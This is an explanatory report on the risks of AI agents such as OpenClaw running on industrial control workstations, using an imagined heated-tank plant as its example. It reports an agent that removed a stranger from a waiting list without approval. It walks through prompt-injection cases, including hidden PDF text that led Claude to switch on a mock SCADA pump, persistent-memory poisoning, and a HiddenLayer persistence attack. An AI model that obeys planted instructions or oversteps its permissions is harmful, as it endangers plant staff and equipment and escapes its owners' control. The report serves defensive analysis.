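# Security risks of AI agents with broad permissions in industrial control systems

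## What is an industrial control system, and what does an AI agent do there?

An industrial control system is the set of controllers, computers and networks that monitor and control a physical process, such as a chemical reactor, a bottling line or a town's water supply. It is part of operational technology (OT), which includes all hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment. Office computers and business software are instead called information technology (IT). An AI agent is software in which a large language model chooses actions, carries them out through other programs and uses the results to choose the next one.

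Industrial companies have begun to run such agents on or near the computers that staff use to monitor, control and program plant equipment. An agent there can save staff a lot of work, but it can also change what the plant does if an outsider tricks it or it makes a mistake. How bad that would be depends on what the agent can reach and what lies between a command and its physical effect.

### A heated tank and its controls

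An imaginary bottle-washing plant has a tank that holds 1,000 litres of water. A valve lets cold water in, a 30-kilowatt electric heater warms it, and a pump sends it to the washing line. One sensor measures the water's temperature and another measures its level. Wires run from both sensors to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer in a cabinet beside the tank. Other wires run from the PLC to the heater, pump and valve, which engineers call actuators. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes this arrangement in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) as a control loop, in which sensors report measurements, a controller compares them with target values, and actuators change the process.

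The PLC repeats a short cycle, called a scan, for as long as it runs. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a scan as the controller reading the sensor values, evaluating its program using stored data and the operators' settings, and sending new commands to the actuators. Suppose the target temperature, or setpoint, is 60 °C, and the program switches the heater on below 59 °C and off above 61 °C. If a scan reads 57.8 °C, it switches the heater on. A fraction of a second later, the next scan makes the same comparison with a fresh reading. If somebody writes "heater off" over the network into the memory cell for the heater's output, the next scan will usually overwrite it, but if they write a new setpoint, every later scan will use the new value.

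The program also contains interlocks, which are rules that block an action unless a condition is met. In this tank, the heater may run only while the level is above 40 per cent, because a heating element burns out in air. The pump may run only while the level is above 20 per cent, because running dry wrecks it.

SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) is the software layer above the PLC, through which operators monitor and command many controllers at once. A SCADA server reads data from each controller at fixed intervals (NIST gives 5 and 60 seconds as examples) and can send it new setpoints. The operator station displays the data, and a database called the historian stores past values. NIST reserves the term SCADA for systems spread over distance, such as pipelines, and calls the equivalent within one site a distributed control system, but the difference matters little for what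 an agent can reach. The last computer, the engineering workstation, runs the PLC manufacturer's programming software.

| Part of the tank's controls | What it can change | Who normally commands it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensors | Nothing; they report temperature and level | Nobody |
| PLC | Heater, pump and valve, on every scan | Its own program, within the operator's settings |
| SCADA server and operator station | Setpoints, start and stop commands | Shift operators |
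| Historian | Nothing in the process; it stores readings | Nobody; engineers and managers query it |
| Engineering workstation | The PLC's program, including the interlocks | Control engineers, during planned changes |
| Safety instrumented system | Cuts the heater's power | Nobody in daily work |

The safety instrumented system in the bottom row has its own sensors, logic and actuators, and brings the process to a safe state when a measurement passes a preset limit. In this example, it consists of a second thermometer, a small separate controller and a switch that cuts power to the heater at 85 °C. A real hot-water tank would probably use only a simple thermal cut-out. According to NIST, full safety instrumented systems are typically found in chemical plants, refineries and nuclear facilities. Engineers traditionally kept these systems physically separate from the ordinary controls, with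 no network link between them. Some newer products weaken this separation by exchanging data with the control system or combining both jobs in one device. Attackers have already targeted safety controllers with Triton, malware discovered at a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017.

Suppose someone changes the setpoint from 60 to 80 °C. The water level is normal, so the level interlock does not stop the heater, and the temperature never reaches the 85 °C that would trigger the safety system. The PLC runs its program as written, and the water warms by one degree about every 140 seconds, reaching 80 °C after some 47 minutes, ignoring heat losses. That is hot enough to scald a worker or ruin a batch. An operator may well notice in that time. The operator's screen may also reject values outside a range such as 50 to 70 °C, but if only the screen enforces that range, a message sent directly to the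 PLC can still set 80. An intruder or an agent with access to the engineering workstation could also delete the level interlock, after which the heater could run in an empty tank. NIST advises plants to keep the physical key switch found on many PLCs in its "Run" position except during programming, which helps protect against changes to the program, such as deleting the interlock, but not against changes to the setpoint.

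### Layers of network, and controllers that trust their callers

Most plants arrange these machines in layers, which engineers usually describe with the Purdue model. The tank's sensors and actuators are at level 0, the PLC at level 1, the SCADA server and operator station at level 2, and the historian at level 3 with other site-wide systems. The engineering workstation is usually at level 2 or 3. Levels 4 and 5 are the office and company networks, with email, web browsers and accounts. A buffer zone, often called a DMZ (demilitarised zone), sits between the office and the plant. It is a small network where the two sides exchange data without connecting to each other directly.

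NIST recommends firewall rules that allow connections only between neighbouring layers, so that an office computer at level 4 can't open a connection to a PLC. Practice varies more for traffic leaving the control network, and NIST warns that unmanaged outbound connections can be a significant risk. An agent at level 2 whose language model runs in a cloud data centre needs an outbound path for every step it takes, so whoever installs the agent has to open one.

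Security priorities also differ between offices and plants. An office security programme protects confidentiality first, then integrity, then availability. In a plant, according to NIST, safety comes first, followed by availability, integrity and confidentiality. The order differs because a furnace or reactor keeps its heat and pressure while its controller restarts, and a continuous process can't simply stop and resume, whereas restarting a crashed office server loses an hour's work. Plant operators therefore schedule outages days or weeks ahead and test every software change thoroughly before installing it. NIST considers any security measure that impairs safety unacceptable, which would rule out a login prompt that delays an emergency stop.

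Control equipment also stays in use for a long time because of the same caution. It commonly lasts 10 to 15 years, and some systems run for more than 20, while office computers last three to five. Many older devices have no encryption, error log or password protection, and often lack the spare computing power to add them.

The protocols these devices use to communicate are as old as the devices, or older. Modbus, a widely used industrial protocol, dates from 1979. A Modbus command to change a value contains the number of a memory register and the new value, but no field for authenticating the sender. Its designers built it for a cable inside a cabinet or a building, where every connected device belonged to the plant. In the example, the PLC has no way to check whether "register 12 = 80" came from the operator station or from another computer on the same network.

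Secure versions of industrial protocols "have been available for over two decades", according to February 2026 guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), quoted by MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. CISA found them little used and interviewed plant owners and operators to learn why, according to WaterISAC's *CISA Releases “Barriers to Secure OT Communication” Guidance for Owners and Operators* (2026). Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* lists cost and fear of losing availability as major reasons. Some owners keep the old protocol and put a gateway in front of it that authenticates traffic between network segments. Messages inside the segment behind the gateway are still not authenticated, so a program already running there has whatever authority its network position gives it.

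### What an agent does, step by step

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. To make an agent, a programmer surrounds the model with an ordinary program, usually called the host or runner, that gives it tools. A tool is a function the agent may call, for example to run a command, read a file or write a value to SCADA. Suppose an engineer types, "Why was the tank cold this morning?"

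1. The host assembles the context, which is all the text the model will see: standing instructions, a list of tools with a description of each, any notes from earlier sessions, and the engineer's question.
2. The model reads the context and produces either an answer or a tool call, a short structured text that asks, say, for the temperature history from 22:00 to 06:00.
3. The host checks that the call has the right form and carries it out, using whatever accounts and permissions the host itself has.
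4. The host appends the result to the context. It might show a fall that began at 02:10.
5. The model reads the longer context and makes its next call, perhaps for the heater's fault log.

The loop continues until the model gives a final answer or the host reaches a limit on steps or time. Two features of the loop matter for security. The model acts on the plant only through the host program, so the host's permissions are the ones that matter. The model also receives the engineer's instruction, the tool descriptions and the contents of a retrieved log as text in one context, and has to distinguish instructions from data.

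An agent also behaves differently from a PLC, whose program gives the same output for the same readings and stored values. Language models usually include deliberate randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. They are also slower, taking a few seconds per step, while a PLC scan takes a fraction of a second. An agent therefore fits best in the operator's or engineer's position, giving orders to the controllers, and would be a poor replacement for the tank's PLC.

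The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets agents discover and call tools offered by other software. Before it, programmers had to write a separate connection for each pair of agent and tool. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) sets out three roles: the host is the AI application, a server is a program that provides something to the host, and a client is the part of the host that connects to one server. According to the preceding edition of the specification, Model Context Protocol (2025), servers offer tools, data and ready-made prompts, and may run on the same machine or remotely. For the tank, an engineer could write a small MCP server with two tools, one that reads the temperature and one that changes the setpoint. Any agent that supports MCP could then use both. If the engineer leaves out the second tool, the agent cannot change the setpoint through that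 server, though it may have another way to do so, such as a command line on the same computer.

Many agents also accept skills, which are installable plug-ins that add new instructions or tools. With persistent memory, the host saves notes between sessions and adds them to later contexts. If an agent noted last month that the tank's level sensor sticks, it will start with that note today, even if it is no longer true.

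OpenClaw, the open-source agent that prompted many of the security warnings of 2026, has all of these features. *OpenClaw Explained* (Rowe, 2026) recounts that Peter Steinberger, a software developer, released it in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. Anthropic found the name too close to that of its Claude models, and the project became Moltbot and soon afterwards OpenClaw. It passed 200,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub (a rough measure of interest) in under three months. A non-profit, the OpenClaw Foundation, now develops it.

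Steinberger built OpenClaw as a personal assistant and did not have factories in mind. The user installs it on his own computer and sends it requests through WhatsApp, Slack, Microsoft Teams or another channel. OpenClaw passes each request to a language model of the user's choice and carries out the steps. According to the project's description, an always-on program called the Gateway connects the channels to the tools. OpenClaw needs wide access to files, accounts and the command line to sort email, fill in forms and run scripts, and by April 2026 its users could choose among tens of thousands of skills. Steinberger said that most non-technical people should not install it. Industrial security staff worry about the same program running on an operator station or an engineering workstation, where the command line and the stored accounts give access to plant equipment.

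### From reading manuals to running machines

AI agents in a plant do jobs with very different consequences. At the low-risk end, an agent answers questions from manuals and maintenance records, such as which gasket fits the tank's pump or what fault code 17 means. It only needs to read documents, and a wrong answer can do harm only if a person acts on it. The next step up is answering questions about the plant's past, for which the agent queries the historian. If it works on a copy of the data in the office network, it has no path to the controllers.

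A more direct use is writing PLC code. Zhou and colleagues cite two research systems for this purpose, LLM4PLC and Agents4PLC. The agent drafts a program, and an engineer tests it and loads it into the controller. A faulty program reaches the tank only if the tests and the engineer both miss the error, but it then runs on every scan and may have removed an interlock. The most direct use is to let the agent command running equipment by changing setpoints or calling machine functions.

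Official guidance places most language models far from that last use. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published in December 2025 by nine agencies from seven countries, describes the AI used at each Purdue level. It places mainly predictive models at levels 0 to 3. These are more specialised machine learning models that can, for example, detect early signs of a failing motor. It Places language models and agents typically at levels 4 and 5, where they may use data exported from the plant. The agencies add that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

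Researchers have nevertheless built agents for the control levels. Köhle, Anicic and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing*, connected language models to a simulated factory modelled on a real demonstration line. The authors come from Siemens, one of the largest makers of PLCs, and the Technical University of Munich. Their factory puts wooden blocks on plates. Six stations dispense plates, insert blocks, inspect the product, remove bad blocks or hand over the finished order, and a six-sided conveyor belt links them. Each machine offers its functions through OPC UA, an industrial communication standard by which a device publishes its data and functions for other software to read or call. An MCP server turns each function into a tool. The model sees a name such as "MovePlate", a description and the required inputs, and only the MCP server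 knows the machine's network address. (The paper calls these machine functions "skills", which has nothing to do with OpenClaw's plug-ins.)

Before each model call, a separate program removes tools that can't physically be used at that moment, so the agent can't inspect a plate that isn't in the inspection station. Köhle and colleagues ran nine production tasks ten times each under three arrangements: a single agent with all the tools, a group of station agents that messaged each other, and a coordinating agent with the station agents under it. The single agent and the messaging group each completed 93 per cent of runs, and the coordinated team completed 87 per cent. On the simplest order, the coordinated team needed 18 tool calls and 71 seconds, or about four seconds per call.

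The hard tasks contained silent faults, in which a machine reports success but nothing has moved. When part of the belt failed in this way, the coordinated team found a route around it in all ten runs, the group in five and the single agent in four. The ranking reversed when one station held only defective blocks. The single agent switched to the other station in every run, while the coordinated team did so in only two of ten. In the other eight, the team kept sending plates back and forth between assembly and inspection until time ran out.

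These results show that a mid-sized model running on one workstation can operate machines through standard industrial interfaces and recover from faults it was not programmed to handle. They are much weaker evidence about a real plant, because the factory was a simulation without sensor noise or network delay, and nobody tried to mislead the agents. The authors suggest an alternative in which the agent works out a sequence in simulation and an engineer approves it before it runs on real equipment. They also cite earlier laboratory work by Hofmann and colleagues in which language models called OPC UA functions on real machines.

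The agents in this factory called functions with few valid inputs, and the filter caught impossible values. A setpoint is harder to protect with a filter because the software accepts both 60 °C and 80 °C as valid numbers, and only someone who knows the process can tell which values are wrong on a given day.

### The plant's own agent and the attacker's agent

The agents in these examples are all deployed agents, meaning that the plant's own staff or suppliers installed them for legitimate work. A deployed agent starts with the accounts, tools and network access its owners gave it, and often with the names and meanings of the plant's variables. It may do harm because it misreads a situation or because someone has planted instructions in the material it reads. In the second case, the intruder can use an agent the plant already trusts, without needing their own software inside the control network.

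An attacker's agent is one that an intruder, or a researcher playing an intruder, directs against a plant. Zhou and colleagues test this kind of agent on real PLCs connected to simulated processes. Their agent starts with a network connection to a PLC, a general description of the process and a harmful goal. It can use a command line, the Python programming language and public software libraries for industrial protocols. It is not told which protocol the PLC uses or which register holds which value, so it has to find out by trial. In the tank example, the agent would have a connection to the PLC and the goal of overheating the water, but would still have to find out that register 12 holds the setpoint.

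An attacker's agent and a deployed agent run the same loop of model, tool call and result, and could use the same language model. Firewalls and passwords may keep an attacker's agent away from the PLC, whereas a deployed agent with write access (the ability to change values, settings or programs) is already past them with its owner's consent. But a deployed agent usually has a harmless instruction and a model trained to refuse harmful ones, so an intruder first has to get it to act against its owner.

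Most published experiments on physical consequences concern attackers' agents, while most warnings about OpenClaw and similar software concern agents that plants deploy themselves. The success rate of an attacker's agent can show what a language model is able to do once it reaches a controller, but it isn't enough to estimate the risk from a plant's own agent. That risk also depends on how often the agent would attempt such an action, which depends heavily on the permissions the plant has given it.

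## How do broad permissions turn an assistant into a route to the control system?

On 12 March 2026 the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Center, a Chinese state research body, issued a warning about OpenClaw in industry. The Chinese news site Huanqiu reprinted the full text as *国家工业信息安全发展研究中心发布关于工业领域OpenClaw应用的风险预警通报* (2026). According to the Center, companies are adopting OpenClaw in design, production and maintenance at a growing pace. It fears that outsiders could use planted instructions or a poisoned plug-in to take over an installation if the owner neither limits its permissions nor audits what it does.

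The Center first lists risks to industrial hosts, meaning operator stations and engineering workstations, where OpenClaw needs high system permissions. The agent may exceed its authority, ignore an operator's legitimate instructions and issue wrong ones, which could scramble parameters, stop production lines, wreck machines or cause accidents. The Center also expects leaks, because a malicious plug-in could steal drawings and API keys (the passwords that programs use with one another), or the agent could misread a request and publish process parameters that the plant meant to keep isolated. Lastly, attackers could target the agent itself. If its management page is open to the internet, they can find it by scanning, break in through a known flaw, and use the agent's scripts and network access to explore the rest of the company's network.

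### What evidence supports the warning

The only number the notice gives is about 80 disclosed vulnerabilities. It includes no incidents, test results or count of industrial installations, though other sources provide some of this information.

The claims about exposure and software flaws have the best support. Two days before the notice, China's national computer emergency team called OpenClaw's default security settings "extremely fragile", as China Daily (2026) reported. MITRE (2026), a US non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, had by then investigated four OpenClaw cases. In one, a researcher found hundreds of control pages on the public internet, read stored credentials for connected services, and gained full control of the agent's container (an isolated software environment). In another, a single click on a crafted link switched off the agent's confirmation prompts and ran commands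 on the computer itself.

Counts of OpenClaw's vulnerabilities and exposed installations vary widely. A Chinese college's IT notice, *OpenClaw安全性风险全链路分析及提示*, gives at least 110 disclosed vulnerabilities by 28 February, more than the Center reported two weeks later. It also cites the security-rating firm SecurityScorecard for over 135,000 installations exposed to the internet, while a university's notice, *关于OpenClaw智能体软件的安全使用提示*, gives over 340,000. Both installation counts cover the whole internet, including home computers, so they don't show how many exposed agents are in plants. The default network setting has also changed. Older versions accepted connections on every network interface, according to the university's notice, whereas freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* describes a Gateway that by default accepts them only from its own machine. The Center's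 warning about unchanged default settings therefore applies more to older versions than to newer ones.

There is also decent evidence for attacks through malicious plug-ins. MITRE describes a demonstration in which researchers uploaded a poisoned skill to a public registry. The skill was downloaded more than 4,000 times within an hour, partly because a flaw in the registry's interface made it look trustworthy. MITRE classes this kind of supply-chain attack as one that real attackers have already used.

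The Center offers no evidence for its worst case, the loss of production control. It asserts that OpenClaw's permission controls have inherent defects and that the agent oversteps very easily, but it cites no plant where this happened and no test of it. The nearest support comes from outside industry. In August 2026, ASD's ACSC (2026), the Australian government's cyber security centre, described an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to complete its user's task. The user had not approved this, and the agent could not undo it. This case makes overreach credible but doesn't show how often it would happen on an operator station. For now, the Center's worst case rests on an argument about what an agent on such a computer could do and who could make it do it.

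### What the agent inherits from its host

An operating system decides what a program may do mainly by which account started it. If an engineer at the bottle-washing plant starts OpenClaw from her own account on the engineering workstation, the agent can read every file and start every program that she can. Evie Platform, which sells a product built on OpenClaw, tells its customers in *Security* that an agent with shell access "can do anything your OS user can do".

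On this workstation, the agent can use browser cookies that keep the engineer logged in to other systems, along with passwords saved on the disk. The project files contain the PLC's program and the list showing that register 12 is the temperature setpoint, so the agent doesn't have to find it by trial. The programming software may already have a live connection to the PLC, and the SCADA client has probably been logged in since the shift began. OpenClaw can operate desktop programs, so it can send commands through those sessions under the engineer's or operator's login. If a host keeps sessions open to many controllers, the agent can use all of them. Without any session, it could write a short script and send the Modbus message itself, because the firewall already lets this workstation reach the PLC and the PLC doesn't check who sent the message.

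The agent gets all this access through the account it runs under, so nobody at the plant has to grant it separately. OpenClaw's defaults don't narrow it much. According to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, an installation with a single trusted operator runs commands on the host without asking for approval, which the developers describe as intentional. An owner can turn on approval prompts or run the agent in a sandbox with fewer rights.

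Even with full access to the engineer's account, the agent can't turn the PLC's physical key switch or disable a safety system that is wired separately. Zhou and colleagues point out that write access doesn't guarantee a successful attack on the process either, because the control logic and the process itself may counteract a bad value.

### The confused deputy

The engineer may have every right to change the setpoint, but someone without that right could get her agent to do it. Computer scientists call a program in this position a confused deputy. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into something a computer can run, and could name a file to receive its debugging notes. The compiler also had permission to write to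 a protected directory, where it recorded statistics about its own use and where Tymshare kept its billing records. One customer named the billing file as the place for his debugging notes. He had no right to overwrite it, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permission, so the notes replaced the billing records.

Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, and could not specify which one it was using for a given write. The code had been correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong when Tymshare added the licence. Something similar happens when a plant takes an assistant that sorted email harmlessly on a laptop and installs it on an engineering workstation. The software is the same, but every request it accepts now runs with the workstation's authority.

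*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused deputy using a set *R* of permitted pairs, each made up of a person or program and a resource it may access. An agent acts as a confused deputy when it accesses a resource on a user's behalf and (agent, resource) is in *R* but (user, resource) is not. In the paper's example, an employee who can't open the personnel database asks for everybody's salary from an agent that can open it. At the tank, the user could be a contractor who may read maintenance notes but not change settings, and who writes in the group chat, "Please put the tank at 80 for a cleaning test."

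That definition assumes the system has identified the user. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) extends the idea to strangers whose text the agent merely reads, and lists three differences from Hardy's case. First, the agent's decision depends on the wording of its context and partly on chance, so a request that fails today may work tomorrow. Second, authority passes along a chain of people, agents and services. Third, the harmful request comes inside a document, an email or a tool's output, whereas Hardy's customer had to issue an explicit command. In the paper's worked example, a user asks an agent to summarise invoices from an inbox, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The agent hands the job to a finance agent without passing on the read-only limit, and the payment service receives a valid credential and pays. The service can verify the credential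 but cannot detect that a stranger's email prompted the request.

The same problem hampers the investigation afterwards. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by ASD's ACSC and five other agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, includes a scenario in which an intruder uses a procurement agent's excessive rights to alter contracts and approve payments. Because the agent acts under a trusted identity, the logs look legitimate, which delays detection. The plant's log would likewise show the contractor's 80 °C as a setpoint change by the engineer.

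Checking each action against the rights of whoever requested it would prevent much of this, but common software for building agents leaves that check to the programmer. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) read the source code of three such packages: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the payment company Stripe's Agent Toolkit. All three let a programmer choose which tools an agent has, but by default none checks whether a particular call, with its particular values, is allowed before carrying it out. In a mock shop, LangChain's default code changed the payout account to an attacker's because the tool existed and the account number was in the right format. The audit didn't cover OpenClaw, and Mellafe Zuvic was promoting his own remedy, but the same flaw would apply to the tank, since 80 is a temperature in a valid format.

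Security specialists disagree about whether agents create a new kind of danger. Trend Micro, a security company, says OpenClaw amplifies existing categories of risk without adding any, whereas MITRE describes "entirely new exploit execution paths". Hardy's story supports Trend Micro's view that the category of risk is not new. But MITRE has a point about the paths, because Hardy's customer needed an account and the name of a protected file, while an outsider may now need only the address of an inbox that the agent reads.

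### Four features that widen the route

The Center attributes the danger to four features of OpenClaw: blurred trust boundaries, unified access through many channels, flexible calling of large models, and persistent memory. It doesn't explain how any of them would affect an operator station.

An ordinary operator station has a simple trust boundary: whoever logs in may give commands. An agent blurs this boundary because its model receives commands and reference material as the same kind of text. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "instruction boundary collapse" for cases where the model treats content it should only read as a directive. OpenClaw also removes boundaries between people. According to its documentation, everyone who can message an agent with tools shares that agent's authority over the tools, and the developers support this only for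 one operator or a team whose members trust each other. If a plant puts its shift operators, maintenance staff and a supplier's technician in one chat group with the agent, the technician can ask it to do anything the operator station can do. By default, an agent outside a sandbox can also read the conversations of every other user on the same Gateway.

Unified access lets all those people reach the station from anywhere through ordinary messaging apps. The station used to take input from a keyboard and the control network, and now it also takes input from phones. The firewall between office and plant does little to prevent this, because it blocks connections from outside, while the agent collects its messages over an outbound connection that the owner has allowed. Somebody who steals a contractor's unlocked phone could send messages to the operator station without attacking the plant's network.

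When an assistant can call different models, its owner can replace the model that makes the decisions without changing any permissions. Mellafe Zuvic summarises a companion test of 27 models, in which the testers planted instructions that posed as a necessary part of the user's task. Twelve cheaper models tried to carry out the unauthorised action in 60 per cent of trials on average, and fifteen flagship models in 19 per cent. Individual models ranged from none of the trials (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) to all of them (GPT-4o mini). These were attempts in a sandbox, not successful break-ins, and the comparison between the two groups has no confidence interval. Even so, a plant that switches to a cheaper model could raise its risk considerably without noticing, because its list of permissions would stay the same.

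Persistent memory lets planted text take effect long after it arrives. MITRE found that OpenClaw stores web pages, users' commands and plug-in output in the same way, with no record of how far to trust each and no expiry date. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how a document that an agent retrieves during a routine search can corrupt its long-term memory and influence an unrelated session weeks later. Suppose an attacker's email in March states that the washing line has run at 80 °C since the pump was overhauled, and the agent makes a note of it. In April, after a power cut, an operator asks the agent to restore the normal settings, and it sets the temperature to 80 °C. A search through April's messages would find nothing wrong, because the operator's request was legitimate and the attacker's email arrived in March.

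### Counting the paths from outsider to action

A plant can roughly estimate its exposure by listing the channels through which outsiders can write to the agent and the actions the agent can take. Suppose the agent on the engineering workstation reads a maintenance mailbox, a chat group that includes contractors, and web pages it looks up. It can act on the plant through two tools, a command line and a SCADA tool that writes setpoints. Text from any of the three channels can lead the agent to use either tool, which gives 3 × 2 = 6 paths.

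| Where the outsider writes | Through the command line | Through the SCADA tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maintenance mailbox | An email asks for a "diagnostic" script, which alters PLC settings | An email gives 80 °C as the new normal value |
| Chat group with contractors | A contractor's stolen account asks the agent to run a file | The same account asks for a hotter tank |
| Web pages | A fake repair guide includes a harmful command | A fake data sheet recommends 80 °C |

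Each new channel adds as many paths as there are tools. If the plant also connects a supplier's ticket system, the number of paths rises from six to eight. Removing a tool eliminates one path per channel, so without the SCADA tool, the original six paths would drop to three.

Removing either the SCADA tool or the command line halves the count to three, but removing the command line reduces the risk more. If the plant removes only the SCADA tool, an outsider can still get the agent to write a script that sends the setpoint to the PLC, so the tank is about as exposed as before. If the plant removes only the command line, the outsider can only change setpoints, and only within whatever range the SCADA tool enforces. The agent can no longer alter the PLC's program or search the disk for passwords.

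The number of paths also doesn't show how likely an attack is to succeed. Suppose each of the six has a 1 per cent chance of being used successfully within a year. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 5.9 per cent. But they are unlikely to be independent, because all six go through the same model. If success depends entirely on whether that model follows instructions in planted text, the paths may all succeed or fail together, and the chance that at least one succeeds could be close to 1 per cent. A plant with a single path that works 30 per cent of the time has a far greater risk in either case. These percentages are invented, as nobody has published measured ones for plants. The count also leaves out whether anyone wants to attack, whether an operator would notice, and whether the action would disturb the process. It is useful for comparing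 two set-ups of the same agent and for finding connections that no one needs.

### Plant data and the outside model

The table covers only actions that change something in the plant. An agent can also do damage by sending information out. An agent that uses a cloud-hosted model sends information out as part of its normal work, because its whole context goes to the model at every step.

When the engineer asks why the tank was cold this morning, the agent fetches the night's temperatures and sends them to the model's provider with every later step. If it next opens the project file to check the heater's interlock, it may also send the control program and the register list. The provider would then have a description of how the plant works, even though the engineer attached no files.

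Those two kinds of data differ in how long they stay useful to an attacker. CISA and its partner agencies write that network diagrams, equipment inventories, logic diagrams and schematics are highly valuable to adversaries and have "enduring value". Measurements such as temperatures and flow rates lose their value sooner, though they can reveal a plant's activity and may persist if a provider uses them to train a model. The agencies also warn that foreign providers are subject to their own governments' laws and may have to follow directions against the customer's interests. An intruder who obtains this data can plan a more precise physical attack. In the tank example, an attacker's agent with the register list would not have to search for register 12.

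Limiting where an agent may send data doesn't rule out leaks. *DelegateGuard* (2026) proves that a monitor which ignores the content and quantity of data can't prevent leakage to a destination that is both authorised and visible to outsiders. A cloud model is one such destination, because the plant has approved the connection and another company runs the model. A supplier the agent is allowed to email is another. The agent may have permission both to read the project file and to email a supplier, but if it does one after the other, it may give away the plant's control logic. Chu describes this as harm from a combination of authorised actions that are each harmless alone.

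The cloud model also makes the agent depend on an internet connection and another company's service. If either fails, the agent stops, perhaps halfway through a task, with one setpoint changed and a second still at its old value. The PLC keeps running, but the operators have to find out which changes the agent made. A slow connection can cause a milder version of this problem if the process changes before the agent's next command arrives.

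A plant can avoid the outside provider by running a model on its own hardware, as Köhle and colleagues did in their simulated factory. This keeps the context inside the plant and ends the dependence on the internet link, but a model small enough for a workstation may be easier to mislead. In the tests that Mellafe Zuvic summarises, Gemma 3 12B, a model of about that size, never attempted the unauthorised action when the planted instruction was crude, but attempted it in 57 per cent of 70 trials when the instruction was disguised as part of the task. If such a model also has an email tool, it can still send the project file out of the plant.

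## How can an outsider take control of an agent that a plant trusts?

An outsider can hijack a plant's agent by hiding instructions in something it reads, such as an email or a web page. They can also attack the program around the model by older methods, such as through a management page left open to the internet, a software flaw or a malicious plug-in. Researchers have made all of these attacks work against OpenClaw or similar agents. There is much less evidence from industry. In the clearest demonstration on control software, the attack turned on a pump that existed only in a mock-up.

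### Why a model can't reliably tell data from instructions

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, and the agent follows them. Suppose a supplier's quotation for a pump seal arrives in the bottle-washing plant's maintenance mailbox, with an extra line in white text on the white page. The engineer can't see the line, but the program that extracts the text ignores colour, so the model receives it along with the prices. If the engineer asks for a summary, the model's context contains her request, the quotation and the attacker's line, one after another.

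Programmers solved a similar problem in databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field such as the name box of a web form, and a badly written program runs them. The usual remedy is to send the command and the name to the database separately, so that the database never treats the name as a command. A language model has no separate channel for data. It receives a single sequence of word fragments and predicts what should come next, and any fragment can influence the prediction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, warns developers that current models "simply do not enforce a security boundary" between instructions and data.

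Developers can mark retrieved text as untrusted and train the model to ignore commands inside it. This makes a hijack less likely, but the model has learned a tendency from examples, and an attacker can look for wording they didn't cover. A rule never to follow instructions in documents would make many agents useless, because an engineer who writes "carry out the checks in this work order" wants the agent to act on a document. Whether a line in the work order is legitimate depends on who wrote it and what the engineer meant, and the model has to infer both from text that an attacker may have written.

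### The salary request that switched on a pump

In July 2025, the industrial security blogger veganmosfet built a simple imitation of Siemens WinCC V8, a SCADA product, and tried this attack on it, as described in *From Prompt to Plant Shutdown*. The agent was Claude Desktop, Anthropic's application for personal computers, running the Claude Sonnet 4 model. A free MCP server made for WinCC V8 connected the agent to the imitation and let it read and write tags, which are WinCC's names for individual values in the plant, such as whether a pump is on.

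In the scenario, an engineer uses the same assistant for SCADA work and office chores. She receives an email with a PDF attached and asks for a summary. The visible text is an ordinary request for a salary review. The last sentence, in tiny white letters, is an instruction to the agent to switch on the main pump. It is partly encoded, so a person who found it couldn't read it at a glance. Claude summarized the salary request correctly, then called the tag-writing tool with the pump as its target.

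No part of the chain malfunctioned in the usual sense, and veganmosfet found no bug in the MCP server, which carried out a valid call from an application entitled to make it. The attack depended on two earlier decisions by the plant's own staff. First, they installed a server with write access, without which the model would have had no tool for starting a pump. Second, the engineer chose "always accept" for writing tags because she was tired of Claude Desktop's questions, which it normally asks before running a tool. Without that setting, she would have seen a request to write to a pump while she was waiting for a summary of a letter, and she might well have refused it.

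The pump's damage to several machines at the end of the story is fictional, because the mock-up had no machines. It also had no PLC program between the tag and the pump. At the bottle-washing plant, the level interlock would stop such a command only if the water were too low. veganmosfet also knew the pump's tag and the name of the writing tool, which is unrealistic because a stranger would have to learn them first or get the agent to look them up. A single success with one model, with no count of failed attempts, can't show how often the attack would work. In *Models, Agents and Prompt Injections* (November 2025), veganmosfet induced all six models tested to write to a mock SCADA system through an agent that had no permission checks.

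An injection can also outlast the task in which it arrives. MITRE describes a demonstration on OpenClaw by researchers at HiddenLayer, an AI security company. They prepared a web page that imitated OpenClaw's internal control markers, and when the agent read it, the agent ran a script without asking. The script added instructions to the text that the model receives at the start of every later session, which let the researchers send new commands from a remote server. This was possible because the agent had access to a command line. On an engineering workstation, an intruder could use this kind of access to study the PLC project for weeks before changing anything.

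An attacker using this route needs only a way to reach the agent, such as the address of a mailbox it reads, and some idea of what the agent can do. Both of veganmosfet's experiments used mock-ups, and none of the four OpenClaw cases that MITRE investigated was at an industrial site.

### How often current models fall for it

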